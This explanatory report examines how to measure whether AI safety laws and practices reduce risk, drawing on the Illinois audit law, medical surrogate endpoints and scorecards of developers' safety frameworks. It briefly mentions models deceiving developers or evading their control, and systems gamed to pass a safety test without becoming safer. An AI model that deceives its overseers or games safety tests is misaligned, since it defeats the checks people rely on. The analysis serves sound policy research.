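# Indicators and metrics for measuring reductions in AI risk

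## What does it mean to measure a reduction in AI risk?

Measuring a reduction in AI risk means estimating how much an action, usually a law or a company's safety practice, has made harm from AI less likely or less severe. The harms range from frauds that criminals already commit with AI tools to catastrophes that have never happened, such as an attack with a biological weapon designed with AI's help. Governments and AI developers have adopted many policies against these harms, but there is no accepted way to measure whether the policies work. Published research agendas treat this as an open problem. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), for example, lists quantitative assessment of AI risk among the areas that still need research.

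The gap matters because policymakers have to act before they have conclusive evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this an "evidence dilemma" in the second *International AI Safety Report*. Acting early may entrench ineffective rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A working measure would ease the first problem, since officials could identify ineffective rules and repeal them.

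On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the third American state, after California and New York, to put safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. It went further than the other two by requiring a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this requirement to companies with revenue above $500 million a year that train "frontier" models, defined as broadly capable AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 1, 2028, each such company must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and must hire an auditor to check its compliance. How would anyone know, some years later, whether the audits had made people safer?

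### Risk, outcomes and indicators

Standards bodies define "risk" differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares two definitions. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so a chance of unexpected gain also counts. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which concerns safety, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Of the two, the Guide 51 definition fits a law against catastrophes. Risk is then how often a harmful chain of events starts in a stated period, such as a year, times the chance that the chain runs to its end, times the size of the harm.

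A policy can target any factor in that product. Identity checks on customers may deter people from trying to misuse a model, a filter on its answers may stop an attempt partway, and a quick response may limit the damage. Ziosi and colleagues exclude transfers of risk, such as insurance, from their account of mitigation because these move the cost to somebody else without reducing the harm.

The *outcome* is the harm that lawmakers want to reduce. The Illinois Act describes it as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The frontier model must also have contributed in a particular way, such as by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or evading its developer's control.

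An *indicator* is an observable quantity taken as evidence about risk, and a *metric* is the defined procedure for measuring it. For example, one indicator is whether developers fix the weaknesses that auditors find. A metric for it is the share of serious audit findings that the developer had closed 90 days later, as confirmed by the auditor. *Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres* (2026), a proposal for making guidance on AI and children auditable, sensibly requires every metric to specify at least its data source, how often the data are collected and a baseline for comparison. Without a baseline, readers cannot tell whether a closure rate of 70% is an improvement.

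A *proxy* is an indicator that stands in for an outcome nobody can observe directly or in time to act. Compliance with policy is the obvious proxy for safety. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) gives the usual reason for trusting it: policies distil best practice, so following them should tend to produce good results. The paper acknowledges that this can fail when a policy is out of date. That exception is serious because AI changes so fast.

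Indicators also differ in when they become available. A *leading indicator* describes conditions before harm occurs, and a *lagging indicator* counts harm that has occurred. The Illinois General Assembly provided for both. The audit reports describe a developer's controls before any harm occurs. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 72 hours, and from 2029 a state agency must summarize them each year. The incident count will be mostly a lagging indicator, because three of the four kinds of incident in the Act involve actual death, injury or other harm. Only the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, can be reported before anyone is harmed.

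Incident counts need to be divided by *exposure*, the amount of AI use over which incidents are counted, to give a rate. If incidents rise from 10 to 15 a year while AI use triples, the rate per use halves even though the public suffers 50% more incidents. An engineer can use the rate to judge whether a product has improved, but a legislator concerned with total harm also needs the count, because risk over a year depends on how much AI is used that year.

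### The chain from a law to less harm

An audit law can only reduce harm indirectly, through a chain of effects with something measurable at each step. The law leads to audits, the audits change what developers do, those changes make systems safer, safer systems are involved in fewer dangerous events, and fewer dangerous events mean less harm.

| Link | What someone could measure | Why the next link may still fail |
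|---|---|---|
| Audits performed | Completed audits; findings of compliance | The auditor may check documents and little else |
| Changed behaviour | Weaknesses fixed; launches delayed or restricted | The fixes may concern minor weaknesses |
| Safer systems | How often testers obtain dangerous help from a model | Real attackers may use methods that testers did not try |
| Fewer dangerous events | Reported incidents per unit of use | The remaining events may be the most severe |
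| Less harm | Deaths, injuries, money lost | (End of the chain) |

The first link is easy to measure because the law generates the data. The Illinois Act requires the auditor's report to state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary within 30 days. By 2029, anyone could count how many developers passed.

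Song and colleagues define validity as how well a tool measures what it claims to measure. By that standard, the audit results in that count may be a valid measure of compliance but a poor one of risk. The auditor checks compliance with the part of the Act that deals with frameworks, and the developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which it regards a model as dangerous. A company with lax thresholds could follow them faithfully and pass. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a more demanding audit. The auditor would use deep access to non-public information to verify the developer's safety claims, and would evaluate its systems and practices against outside standards, including industry best practice. They warn that auditing could otherwise decline into a "checkbox exercise".

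Even official figures on compliance with a law can be misleading. New York City requires employers to commission independent bias audits of automated hiring tools every year and publish the results, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In December 2025, the State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of this law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city's own agency had found one. The agency's figure alone would have suggested that nearly every company was obeying the law.

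While Illinois legislators debated their bill, TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work. Didech's answer addresses their capacity but not the subjectivity of their judgments. If two competent auditors would reach different verdicts on the same company, the number of passes cannot be compared between companies or years.

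There is less evidence further along the chain. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government bodies that test models before release, found safety issues that developers then fixed. So outside scrutiny can change developers' behaviour and improve a system. But these bodies tested the models directly, and a yearly compliance audit may not find the same problems. Brundage and colleagues also note that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems.

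*Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026), a stress test of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk management framework, similarly found that benefits to governance were easier to show than reductions in risk. To earn full credit for risk reduction, a response only had to give a concrete mechanism by which an action could lower the likelihood or impact of harm. This is a lower standard than a legislature would want, because it does not require a count of harms avoided. Even so, no response earned full credit unless work under the framework spanned levels of the organisation and connected to people with authority, and most responses that met this condition still did not earn it.

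This pattern arises because evidence from early in the chain supports a conclusion about harm only if every later connection holds. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four connections between "audits performed" and "less harm" has an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Evidence from late in the chain requires fewer assumptions, but it arrives more slowly, and more causes besides the law affect it.

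### Three different claims

When people say that a policy "reduced risk", they may mean that risk is low, that it has fallen since last year, or that it is lower than it would have been without the policy (a *counterfactual* claim).

A law can reduce risk even if risk rises after it takes effect. Suppose the yearly probability of a catastrophe was 2% before the audit law and 3% afterwards, but would have reached 4% without it. Most people would not call a 3% risk low, and it is higher than before, but the law removed a quarter of the risk that the public would otherwise have faced. A legislator who compared the two years and voted for repeal would be making things worse. The same comparison can also make an ineffective law look successful. If risk fell from 2% to 1% because criminals lost interest in AI tools, and would have fallen just as far without the law, then the law had no effect.

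It is probably not unusual for a useful AI law to coincide with rising overall risk. Bengio and colleagues report that capabilities are improving rapidly and that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. More capable systems and wider use can increase risk while a policy reduces it, and comparing risk before and after the policy measures only the net change.

Each claim needs different evidence. Showing that risk is low requires an estimate of its absolute level and a decision about how much risk is acceptable. Showing that risk has fallen requires less. A metric that always reads double the true value gives the wrong level but still detects a fall, provided that the error stays constant and nobody changes the metric between measurements. Showing that the policy reduced risk requires more than two accurate measurements, because nobody can measure what the risk would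 have been without the policy. Ziosi and colleagues observe that the planning stage of risk management determines how people will measure success or failure, so that is the time to decide which of these claims a policy's supporters will have to prove.

### Why catastrophes cannot simply be counted

Counting catastrophes, at the end of the chain, would take too long to be a practical way around these difficulties. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe was known to be exactly 1% a year before the law, and the law halves it to 0.5%. An analyst counts the years with a catastrophe over *n* years. She accepts a 5% chance of announcing a reduction when nothing has changed (a one-sided 5% test), and she wants an 80% chance of detecting the halving if it is real (80% power). The normal approximation, which treats the count as following a bell curve, gives the required *n* in three steps.

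1. If nothing has changed, she expects 0.01*n* catastrophes, with a standard deviation of √(0.01 × 0.99 × *n*), or 0.0995√*n*. To keep false alarms at 5%, she announces a reduction only if the count falls below 0.01*n* − 1.645 × 0.0995√*n*.
2. If the law has halved the probability, she expects 0.005*n* catastrophes, with a standard deviation of √(0.005 × 0.995 × *n*), or 0.0705√*n*. For an 80% chance of a count below the cut-off, the cut-off must lie at 0.005*n* + 0.842 × 0.0705√*n*.
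3. Setting the two expressions for the cut-off equal gives 0.005*n* = 0.223√*n*. Hence √*n* = 44.6, and *n* is about 1,990.

She needs to count catastrophes for roughly 2,000 years. Over that time she would expect about 20 without the law and 10 with it, and she would announce a reduction if she counted 12 or fewer.

This calculation generously assumes that she knows the original risk was 1% a year. If she had to estimate it from experience, the corresponding two-sample formula gives about 3,700 years before the law and as many after it. A higher starting risk would help, but halving a probability of 10% a year would still take about 180 years to detect. Ten countries with independent, equal risks would need 200 years each if she pooled their data. In practice, pooling would not shorten the wait much, because many countries use the same few frontier models and so their risks are not independent.

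Several years without a catastrophe are weak evidence of reduced risk for the same reason. The probability of ten years without one is about 90% if the yearly risk is 1%, and about 95% if it is 0.5%. If a government passed an audit law and no catastrophe occurred in the next decade, that would not prove the law worked, because a decade without a catastrophe was very likely anyway.

### Frequent harms

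By the same arithmetic, reductions in frequent harms can be detected much sooner. If 1% of a platform's payments are fraudulent and a new safeguard halves that share, the required number is again about 2,000, but these are payments, and a large platform may handle that many in minutes. Frauds come in clusters, since one gang may attempt hundreds, so an analyst would want a larger sample than the formula suggests, but she could still have it within days or weeks. Discrimination in hiring can be measured in a similar way, because an employer's records may cover thousands of applicants. An auditor can compare how often an automated tool rejects equally qualified people from different groups.

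Even outcomes that can be counted may not be counted well. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but add that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited. Closing this gap for fraud mostly requires better record-keeping, but that would not help measure catastrophes, because there is almost nothing to record.

The best indicator therefore differs by type of risk. For fraud or discrimination, it is usually the rate of the outcome itself, per payment or per decision. For catastrophic misuse or loss of control, policymakers have to rely on leading indicators from earlier in the chain and accept the extra assumptions these require. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) reaches a similar view about the thresholds that determine which AI models a law covers. It agrees that no single threshold metric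 is adequate, because AI systems pose different risks, and it advises lawmakers to keep the power to replace a metric as well as update its value. An index that added all AI harms together would face the same objection. Frequent harms would account for almost all of its yearly changes, so it could fall for a decade while the risk of a catastrophe grew.

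## When can a proxy stand in for the harm itself?

Medical researchers have worked on this question for decades, because they often cannot wait for the outcome they care about. A trial may need many years to show that a drug prolongs life, so they measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour. Doctors call this substitute a "surrogate endpoint" (an endpoint is any outcome that a trial measures). *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use one as their primary outcome, depending on the disease and the definition. It helps to use the word *surrogate* more strictly, only for a proxy that researchers have shown to predict an intervention's effect on the outcome.

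### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of how trial results go unpublished. Heart-attack survivors with frequent premature heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing the extra beats seemed likely to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in two stages. Investigators first tried three drugs on 2,309 heart attack survivors and recorded their heartbeats. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats in 1,727 patients (75%). Only these patients entered the second stage, where they were randomly assigned an active drug or a placebo. So a drug had already improved the proxy in every patient being compared.

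The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) found that after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The risk of death was about 2.5 times as high on the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gave a similar final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

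There had been an earlier warning in a 1980 trial of lorcainide, a related drug, in which 9 of 49 treated patients died, compared with only one patient on placebo. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, the investigators attributed the difference to chance, and the results were not published until 1993. The trial was tiny, but it counted deaths, so it could show that the drug might be killing patients. Doctors could have missed this even if they had recorded the heartbeats of thousands more patients.

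### The Prentice criteria

In the year that the investigators stopped the two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition of a surrogate strict enough to exclude such cases. It requires that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome (Prentice, 1989, *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*). *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) presents his conditions as four criteria relating the treatment *Z*, the proposed surrogate *S* and the true outcome *T*. In AI policy, *Z* might be whether a safety law applies to an AI system, *S* whether the system passes a safety test, and *T* whether it causes a serious incident. The expression f(*T*) means the probability distribution of *T*, and f(*T* | *Z*) its distribution for a given value of *Z*.

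1. f(*S* | *Z*) ≠ f(*S*): the treatment changes the surrogate.
2. f(*T* | *Z*) ≠ f(*T*): the treatment changes the true outcome.
3. f(*T* | *S*) ≠ f(*T*): the surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. f(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = f(*T* | *S*): for anyone who already knows the surrogate, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome.

The fourth criterion does most of the work. With a pass-or-fail test, the probability of an incident under a given policy is

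P(*T* | *Z*) = P(*T* | pass, *Z*) × P(pass | *Z*) + P(*T* | fail, *Z*) × P(fail | *Z*).

If criterion 4 holds, the two incident rates don't depend on *Z*, so the policy can change the number of incidents only by changing how many systems pass. An analyst then needs to know only the pass rate. In the heart trial, the drugs suppressed the beats that predicted death, so if criterion 4 had held, patients taking them would have died at a lower rate. They died at a higher rate, so criterion 4 cannot have held.

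A surrogate with more than two grades can change a great deal without any change in the number of people harmed. Buyse and Molenberghs construct an example with 500 patients in each group and a surrogate with three grades, whose risks are 20%, 50% and 80% with or without treatment. The treatment moves patients out of the middle grade towards both ends, changing the numbers in the three grades from 50, 300 and 150 to 150, 100 and 250, but 280 patients in each group suffer the outcome. Similarly, a policy could push mediocre AI systems towards both the top and the bottom of a safety rating without changing the total harm, and a report that mentioned only the tripling of top ratings would be badly misleading.

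### Why correlation is not enough

Only criterion 3 concerns the correlation between proxy and outcome, and premature heartbeats met it. A proxy and an outcome can be correlated because something else causes both. For example, a badly damaged heart may produce extra beats and also stop suddenly, in which case removing the beats would not repair the damage. Similarly, careful AI developers may do well on a safety test and also have few incidents, but a law that raised careless developers' scores would not necessarily make them careful.

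Improving several real risk factors at once may still reduce harm less than expected. Prentice cites the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which the treated group improved its blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol relative to the control group, but the two groups did not show the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. He suggests that such improvements may take a long time to have an effect and may never fully undo the earlier damage.

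Whether a proxy is a good surrogate also depends on the treatment. Prentice points out that blood pressure may work for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, how often testers can obtain dangerous help from a model might be a reasonable surrogate for the effect of training the model to refuse. It would be useless for judging identity checks on customers, which could prevent misuse without changing the model's answers. So it makes little sense to ask whether a test score is a valid measure of risk without saying which policy it is meant to evaluate.

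Researchers rarely show that a proxy meets all four criteria, because criterion 4 requires an effect to be exactly zero, and failing to find an effect does not prove that there is none. Buyse and Molenberghs give data from a trial of interferon in 190 patients with macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys sight. The proposed surrogate was losing at least two lines on an eye chart after six months, and the true outcome was losing at least three lines after a year. The two were closely related. But among patients without the six-month loss, 9 of 65 on placebo (14%) and 9 of 40 on interferon (23%) had the one-year loss. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −7 to +24 percentage points, so the data are compatible both with criterion 4 and with a large effect that the six-month measure misses.

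Statisticians tried to relax the criterion by estimating what proportion of a treatment's effect the surrogate explains. Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*, object that this quantity is not a proportion, since it can fall below 0 or above 1. Its confidence interval also tends to be very wide unless the trial is large or the treatment has a strong effect. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how often anyone would find a surrogate that met his definition.

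### Comparing effects across many trials

Molenberghs and colleagues recommend *trial-level validation* instead, which uses many trials and treats the quality of a surrogate as a matter of degree. For each trial *i*, researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, α*ᵢ*, and its effect on the true outcome, β*ᵢ*. In the simplest version they then fit a straight line through the pairs:

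β*ᵢ* = θ₀ + θ₁α*ᵢ* + ε*ᵢ*

The last term, ε*ᵢ*, is the part of the effect on the outcome that the surrogate does not predict. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in β*ᵢ* that the line accounts for. It ranges from 0, where the effect on the surrogate does not help predict the effect on the outcome, to 1, where it predicts that effect perfectly.

*Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) quotes guidance for Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the health service, that an association among patients between better surrogate readings and longer survival is not sufficient on its own. The paper also describes the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that would justify concluding that the outcome improves too. This number is practical for a regulator because it allows for the surrogate's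 unreliability. The weaker the relation between a treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome, the more the treatment has to improve the surrogate.

Researchers can test the fitted relation by using it to predict results they already have. Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, leave out one trial's effect on the final outcome, predict it from the surrogates and the remaining trials, and check whether the actual estimate falls within the predicted interval. They repeat this for every trial.

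The drawback is that the sample size is the number of trials, however many patients each trial has. A straight line passes exactly through any two points, so two enormous trials would give an R² of 1 even if the surrogate were poor.

### The surrogate index

When an outcome takes many years to appear, researchers may have no finished trials to compare. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed the *surrogate index* for this situation. It combines several short-term measures into one prediction of a long-term effect. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) describes the method in three steps.

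1. Take historical records that contain the short-term measures *S*, background characteristics *X* and the long-term outcome *T*. Estimate m(*s*, *x*) = E[*T* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*], the average outcome for people with those measures and characteristics.
2. Run a new randomised experiment just long enough to record *S*, and use m to predict each participant's long-term outcome.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the untreated group from the average in the treated group. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

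For example, an analyst could use people's employment and wages in the year after a training course to predict their earnings ten years later. The index combines the early measures in the way that best fits the historical data, so the analyst doesn't have to pick one in advance.

The method depends on three assumptions. The first is *no confounding*, meaning that no unmeasured factor influences both the treatment and the outcome, or both the short-term measures and the outcome. Motivation could easily violate this, since motivated people may earn more both early and late. Estimates from the historical records would then exaggerate the effect of raising early earnings. The second is *full mediation*, meaning that the treatment affects the outcome only through the short-term measures. The third is a *stable relation* between proxy and outcome, meaning that m is the same in the experiment as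 in the historical records.

Hung and Chen partly solve the first problem by using extra measurements that reflect the hidden factor, such as test scores from before a course, to correct for it. When they tried this on Job Corps, an American training programme, their estimates came close to the experimental results in cases where the standard index was biased. They still have to assume full mediation, because no dataset in this set-up records both the treatment people received and their eventual outcomes.

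Confounding can distort the size of an effect and even reverse its apparent direction. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) describes how this reversal can happen even when the treatment is randomly assigned and works entirely through the surrogate. Suppose a streaming service makes a change that greatly increases viewing among loyal subscribers but slightly reduces it among people close to cancelling. Average viewing rises, but so do cancellations. Statisticians call it a *surrogate paradox* when a treatment improves the proxy but worsens the outcome.

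### What online platforms have learned

Online platforms have more experience with this kind of prediction than almost anyone, since those with over 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities concluded at a day-long workshop. Their standard problem was to use a week of data to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm would affect daily use six months later.

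The experts largely agreed that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. At Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. The experts also found that the short-run effect on the metric they cared about is a simple surrogate that is often hard to improve on. They preferred simple measures to elaborate indices partly because managers want to know why a number changed and lose trust in one that nobody can explain.

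The exceptions are more relevant to safety. Facebook disabled some of its defences against low-quality content, including clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. An analyst who stopped at one month would have concluded that the defences hurt the business.

The experts expected indices built from historical records to be biased, because active users differ from inactive ones in many ways that nobody records. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at the radio service Pandora, several methods based on such records gave the wrong answer, sometimes with the wrong sign. Yet two organisations that used biased indices found that they usually led to the same launch decisions as the long-term outcome would have. This is possible because an estimate can be far off in size and still have the right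 sign.

This is a consensus of practitioners, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence about reversals is scarce. Platforms tend to end obviously harmful experiments early, so they have less long-run data on changes that turned out badly. Many organisations run plenty of experiments but too few long ones to build an index from experimental evidence, which takes at least as many long-run experiments as the index has components. The experts concluded that there was no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment.

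AI policy is a much less favourable setting because catastrophes are too rare for a one-week version of the long-term metric to be useful, whereas people use a platform every day. Sigerson and colleagues list rare, one-off events among the cases where the simple approach may perform poorly.

### A surrogate paradox in AI safety

A safety policy could improve its proxy and increase harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 100 AI systems, all used equally, and half of them pass a safety test. Those that pass cause 1 serious incident a year per 100 systems and those that fail cause 5, so the expected total is 0.5 + 2.5 = 3.0 incidents a year.

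The government then introduces a policy that raises the number of passes from 50 to 80, but the 30 systems that newly pass are no safer than before. Perhaps their developers fixed only what the test covers, or trained the systems on its questions. Customers also trust the certificate and use certified systems 1.5 times as much. An analyst who assumes that the old rates still apply would predict 0.8 incidents from the systems that pass and 1.0 from those that fail, or 1.8 in all.

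| Systems | Incidents before | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 that passed all along | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 30 new passers | 1.5 | 0.3 | 2.25 |
| 20 that still fail | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 3.0 | 1.8 | 4.0 |

Incidents rose by a third instead of falling by 40%. Criterion 3 held before the policy, because passing the test did predict fewer incidents. Criterion 4 failed because the incident rate among systems that passed rose from 1 to 3.75 per 100 when the policy took effect.

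The paradox arises only when both problems occur together. If the new passers were no safer but nobody used them more, the total would stay at 3.0. If they had become as safe as the others and use still rose, the total would fall to 2.2. Dividing by exposure would not reveal the increase in harm, because total use has grown by 40% while the rate per unit of use has fallen by about 5%.

### Which conditions can AI policy meet?

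Policies against frequent harms can meet many of the conditions. A payment platform could randomly assign safeguards to different groups of customers, then record how many suspicious payments each safeguard blocks in a week and how much money the customers lose to fraud over the following year. If it did this for several dozen safeguards, it would have enough pairs of effects for trial-level validation. An AI developer could do much the same with filters against scams.

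Proxies are harder to validate for laws, because there are few laws and they usually apply to every large developer at once. The Illinois, California and New York laws cover largely the same companies, so they are not three independent trials. An analyst would also have to estimate each law's effect on the proxy before relating that effect to harm, and that estimate is itself difficult.

Nobody can check criteria 2 and 3 statistically for catastrophes. If no catastrophe has occurred, the outcome is zero for every system, whether or not it passed the test or the law applied to it, so a regression can't estimate either relationship. Researchers could study smaller incidents instead, but those would be another proxy, and the researchers would have to show that a policy which prevents small incidents also prevents catastrophes. The platform experts warned against this kind of extrapolation on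 much easier problems. In their experience, an index performs well only among experiments of the same class, and one built from notification experiments could be very misleading about changes to ranking.

A stable relation between proxy and harm is also doubtful, because AI systems change faster than researchers can validate proxies for them. If an outcome takes two years to observe, a newly validated proxy has been tested only on systems that are at least two years old. This delay matters less in medicine, because the human heart works the same way in 2026 as it did in 1989, but evidence about chatbots that only answer questions may apply poorly to AI agents that carry out tasks on their own.

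Policymakers can do more about full mediation than about the other conditions, because they can choose narrower policies and measure more of their effects. In the invented example, an analyst who had also tracked use would have predicted 2.2 incidents instead of 1.8, which is closer to the actual figure but still too low. It is also easier to argue that a test captures the whole effect of one filter than the whole effect of a licensing law, which may alter prices, the number of competitors and which models people choose. Prentice thought that researchers would usually need such arguments about mechanism in addition to data. For catastrophic risks, they will have to rely almost entirely on those arguments.

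### Acting on an imperfect surrogate

One reply is that these standards are too high for making decisions. A policymaker does not need a perfect surrogate if she knows roughly how wrong it can be. The true change in harm equals the predicted change plus an error, so if the error cannot exceed some bound *B* and the predicted fall is larger than *B*, harm must fall.

This reply is correct, and the invented example shows how much depends on the bound. The predicted fall was 1.2 incidents, and the prediction was wrong by 2.2. Suppose the regulator had good evidence that the new passers would cause at most 2 incidents per 100 systems at the old level of use, and that use would grow by no more than half. The total could then be at most 0.75 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 2.65, below the original 3.0, so she could support the policy without knowing whether the new passers were as safe as the old ones. Even if use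 grew by half, the policy would reduce incidents as long as it brought the new passers' rate at the old level of use down from 5 per 100 to below about 2.8.

Statisticians have methods for estimating such errors, but the methods need data on outcomes. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) estimates the probability of a surrogate paradox in a new study. The method uses completed studies to estimate how much the relation between surrogate and outcome varies, simulates many versions of that relation for the new study, and counts how often the treatment turns out to be harmful. It does not assume that the relation is stable, but it does assume that the relation in the new study varies in the same way as in the old ones. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) uses doubtful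 surrogates only where they appear to improve the estimate, and otherwise uses an estimate that does not assume the surrogate is valid. This method therefore needs the true outcome for at least some participants.

Fraud researchers could obtain such data. For catastrophes, the bound would have to come from expert judgement and arguments about mechanism, and people who disagree about whether a test makes systems safer will disagree about the bound too. The reply therefore doesn't settle the disagreement, although each side would have to say how large an error it thinks possible.

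Medical regulators often approve treatments before they know whether a proxy reliably predicts benefit to patients. The US Food and Drug Administration approved imatinib for a form of leukaemia based on blood measurements, and later studies confirmed that patients lived longer, as Hsiao and Parast recount. It also approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because the drug reduced plaques in the brain, even though two large trials had conflicting results on whether patients benefited, according to Liu and colleagues. Weir and Taylor recommend using conditional approvals more, with regulators reassessing a treatment once trials have measured the outcomes that matter to patients.

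Legislators could copy this by passing an AI law based on a proxy and setting a date to check it against outcomes. That would suit a law against fraud, but with a law against catastrophes, there would probably be no outcomes to examine by that date. Legislators would then have to decide whether to renew the law using the same proxy they had relied on to pass it.

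## Do scores for laws and safety practices track risk?

Several published scorecards already grade AI developers or governments on their safety rules and practices. Legislators can use these scores as a proxy for risk long before any data on outcomes is available. But most of the scores describe the first two links in the chain from a law to less harm, so a rising score is evidence of falling risk only if the later links hold too.

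### How a scorecard produces a number

Assessors start with a list of criteria, such as whether a company has a committee that manages risk. They look for evidence on each criterion, grade it, and combine the grades, weighting each criterion by how much they think it matters.

*Risk Governance* (2025), a score sheet from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, shows how much a single practice can change a company's total score. Its decision-making category has four equally weighted criteria. Anthropic got 25% for assigning someone to each key risk, 0% for having a management risk committee that meets regularly, 75% for its rules on go/no-go decisions and 75% for its procedure for escalating incidents, an average of 44%. Decision-making counts for a quarter of the risk-governance score, which counts for a quarter of the total. If Anthropic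 had scored 100% for its committee, its total would have risen by 100 × ¼ × ¼ × ¼, or about 1.6 points.

The weights reflect opinions about importance, because nobody has data on how much harm such a committee prevents. Averaging also lets strength in one area make up for a gap in another. A company with full marks in three of four equally weighted areas and none in the fourth gets 75%, even if the fourth area covers the only people who could stop a dangerous launch.

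### Twelve developers' safety frameworks

In December 2025, researchers published scores for the safety frameworks of 12 AI developers. These frameworks are voluntary forerunners of the documents that Illinois will require. The researchers ignored the companies' other publications because a framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, whereas a research paper may describe a single experiment.

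They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Some criteria require key risk indicators (measurable signals of how large a risk is) and key control indicators (measurable targets for safeguards). A framework scored 0% on a criterion it never mentioned, 25% if it partially addressed the criterion, and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Firm promises ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed every score for consistency.

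| Score (%) | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 |
| Median of all 12 | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| Best result on every criterion, combined | 47 | 39 | 54 | 75 | 54 |

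Risk governance covers who makes decisions about risk and who checks them. The 12 companies' scores on it ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic, with a median of 20%. A company that matched the best existing commitment on each criterion would have scored 75%, so the typical company could have improved a great deal by adopting commitments that others had already made.

The companies' ranking depends partly on how the four areas are weighted. The researchers weighted them equally, which put Anthropic one point ahead of OpenAI and Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. Doubling the weight of risk analysis and evaluation would put OpenAI first, by 32.2% to 31.6%. Doubling the weight of risk treatment instead would put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta, by 21.8% to 21.0%. Either choice would be reasonable, so a difference of a point or two means very little. The gap between Anthropic and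 Cohere, which scored 8% overall, is more informative because Anthropic scored higher in all four areas, so no choice of weights could reverse their order.

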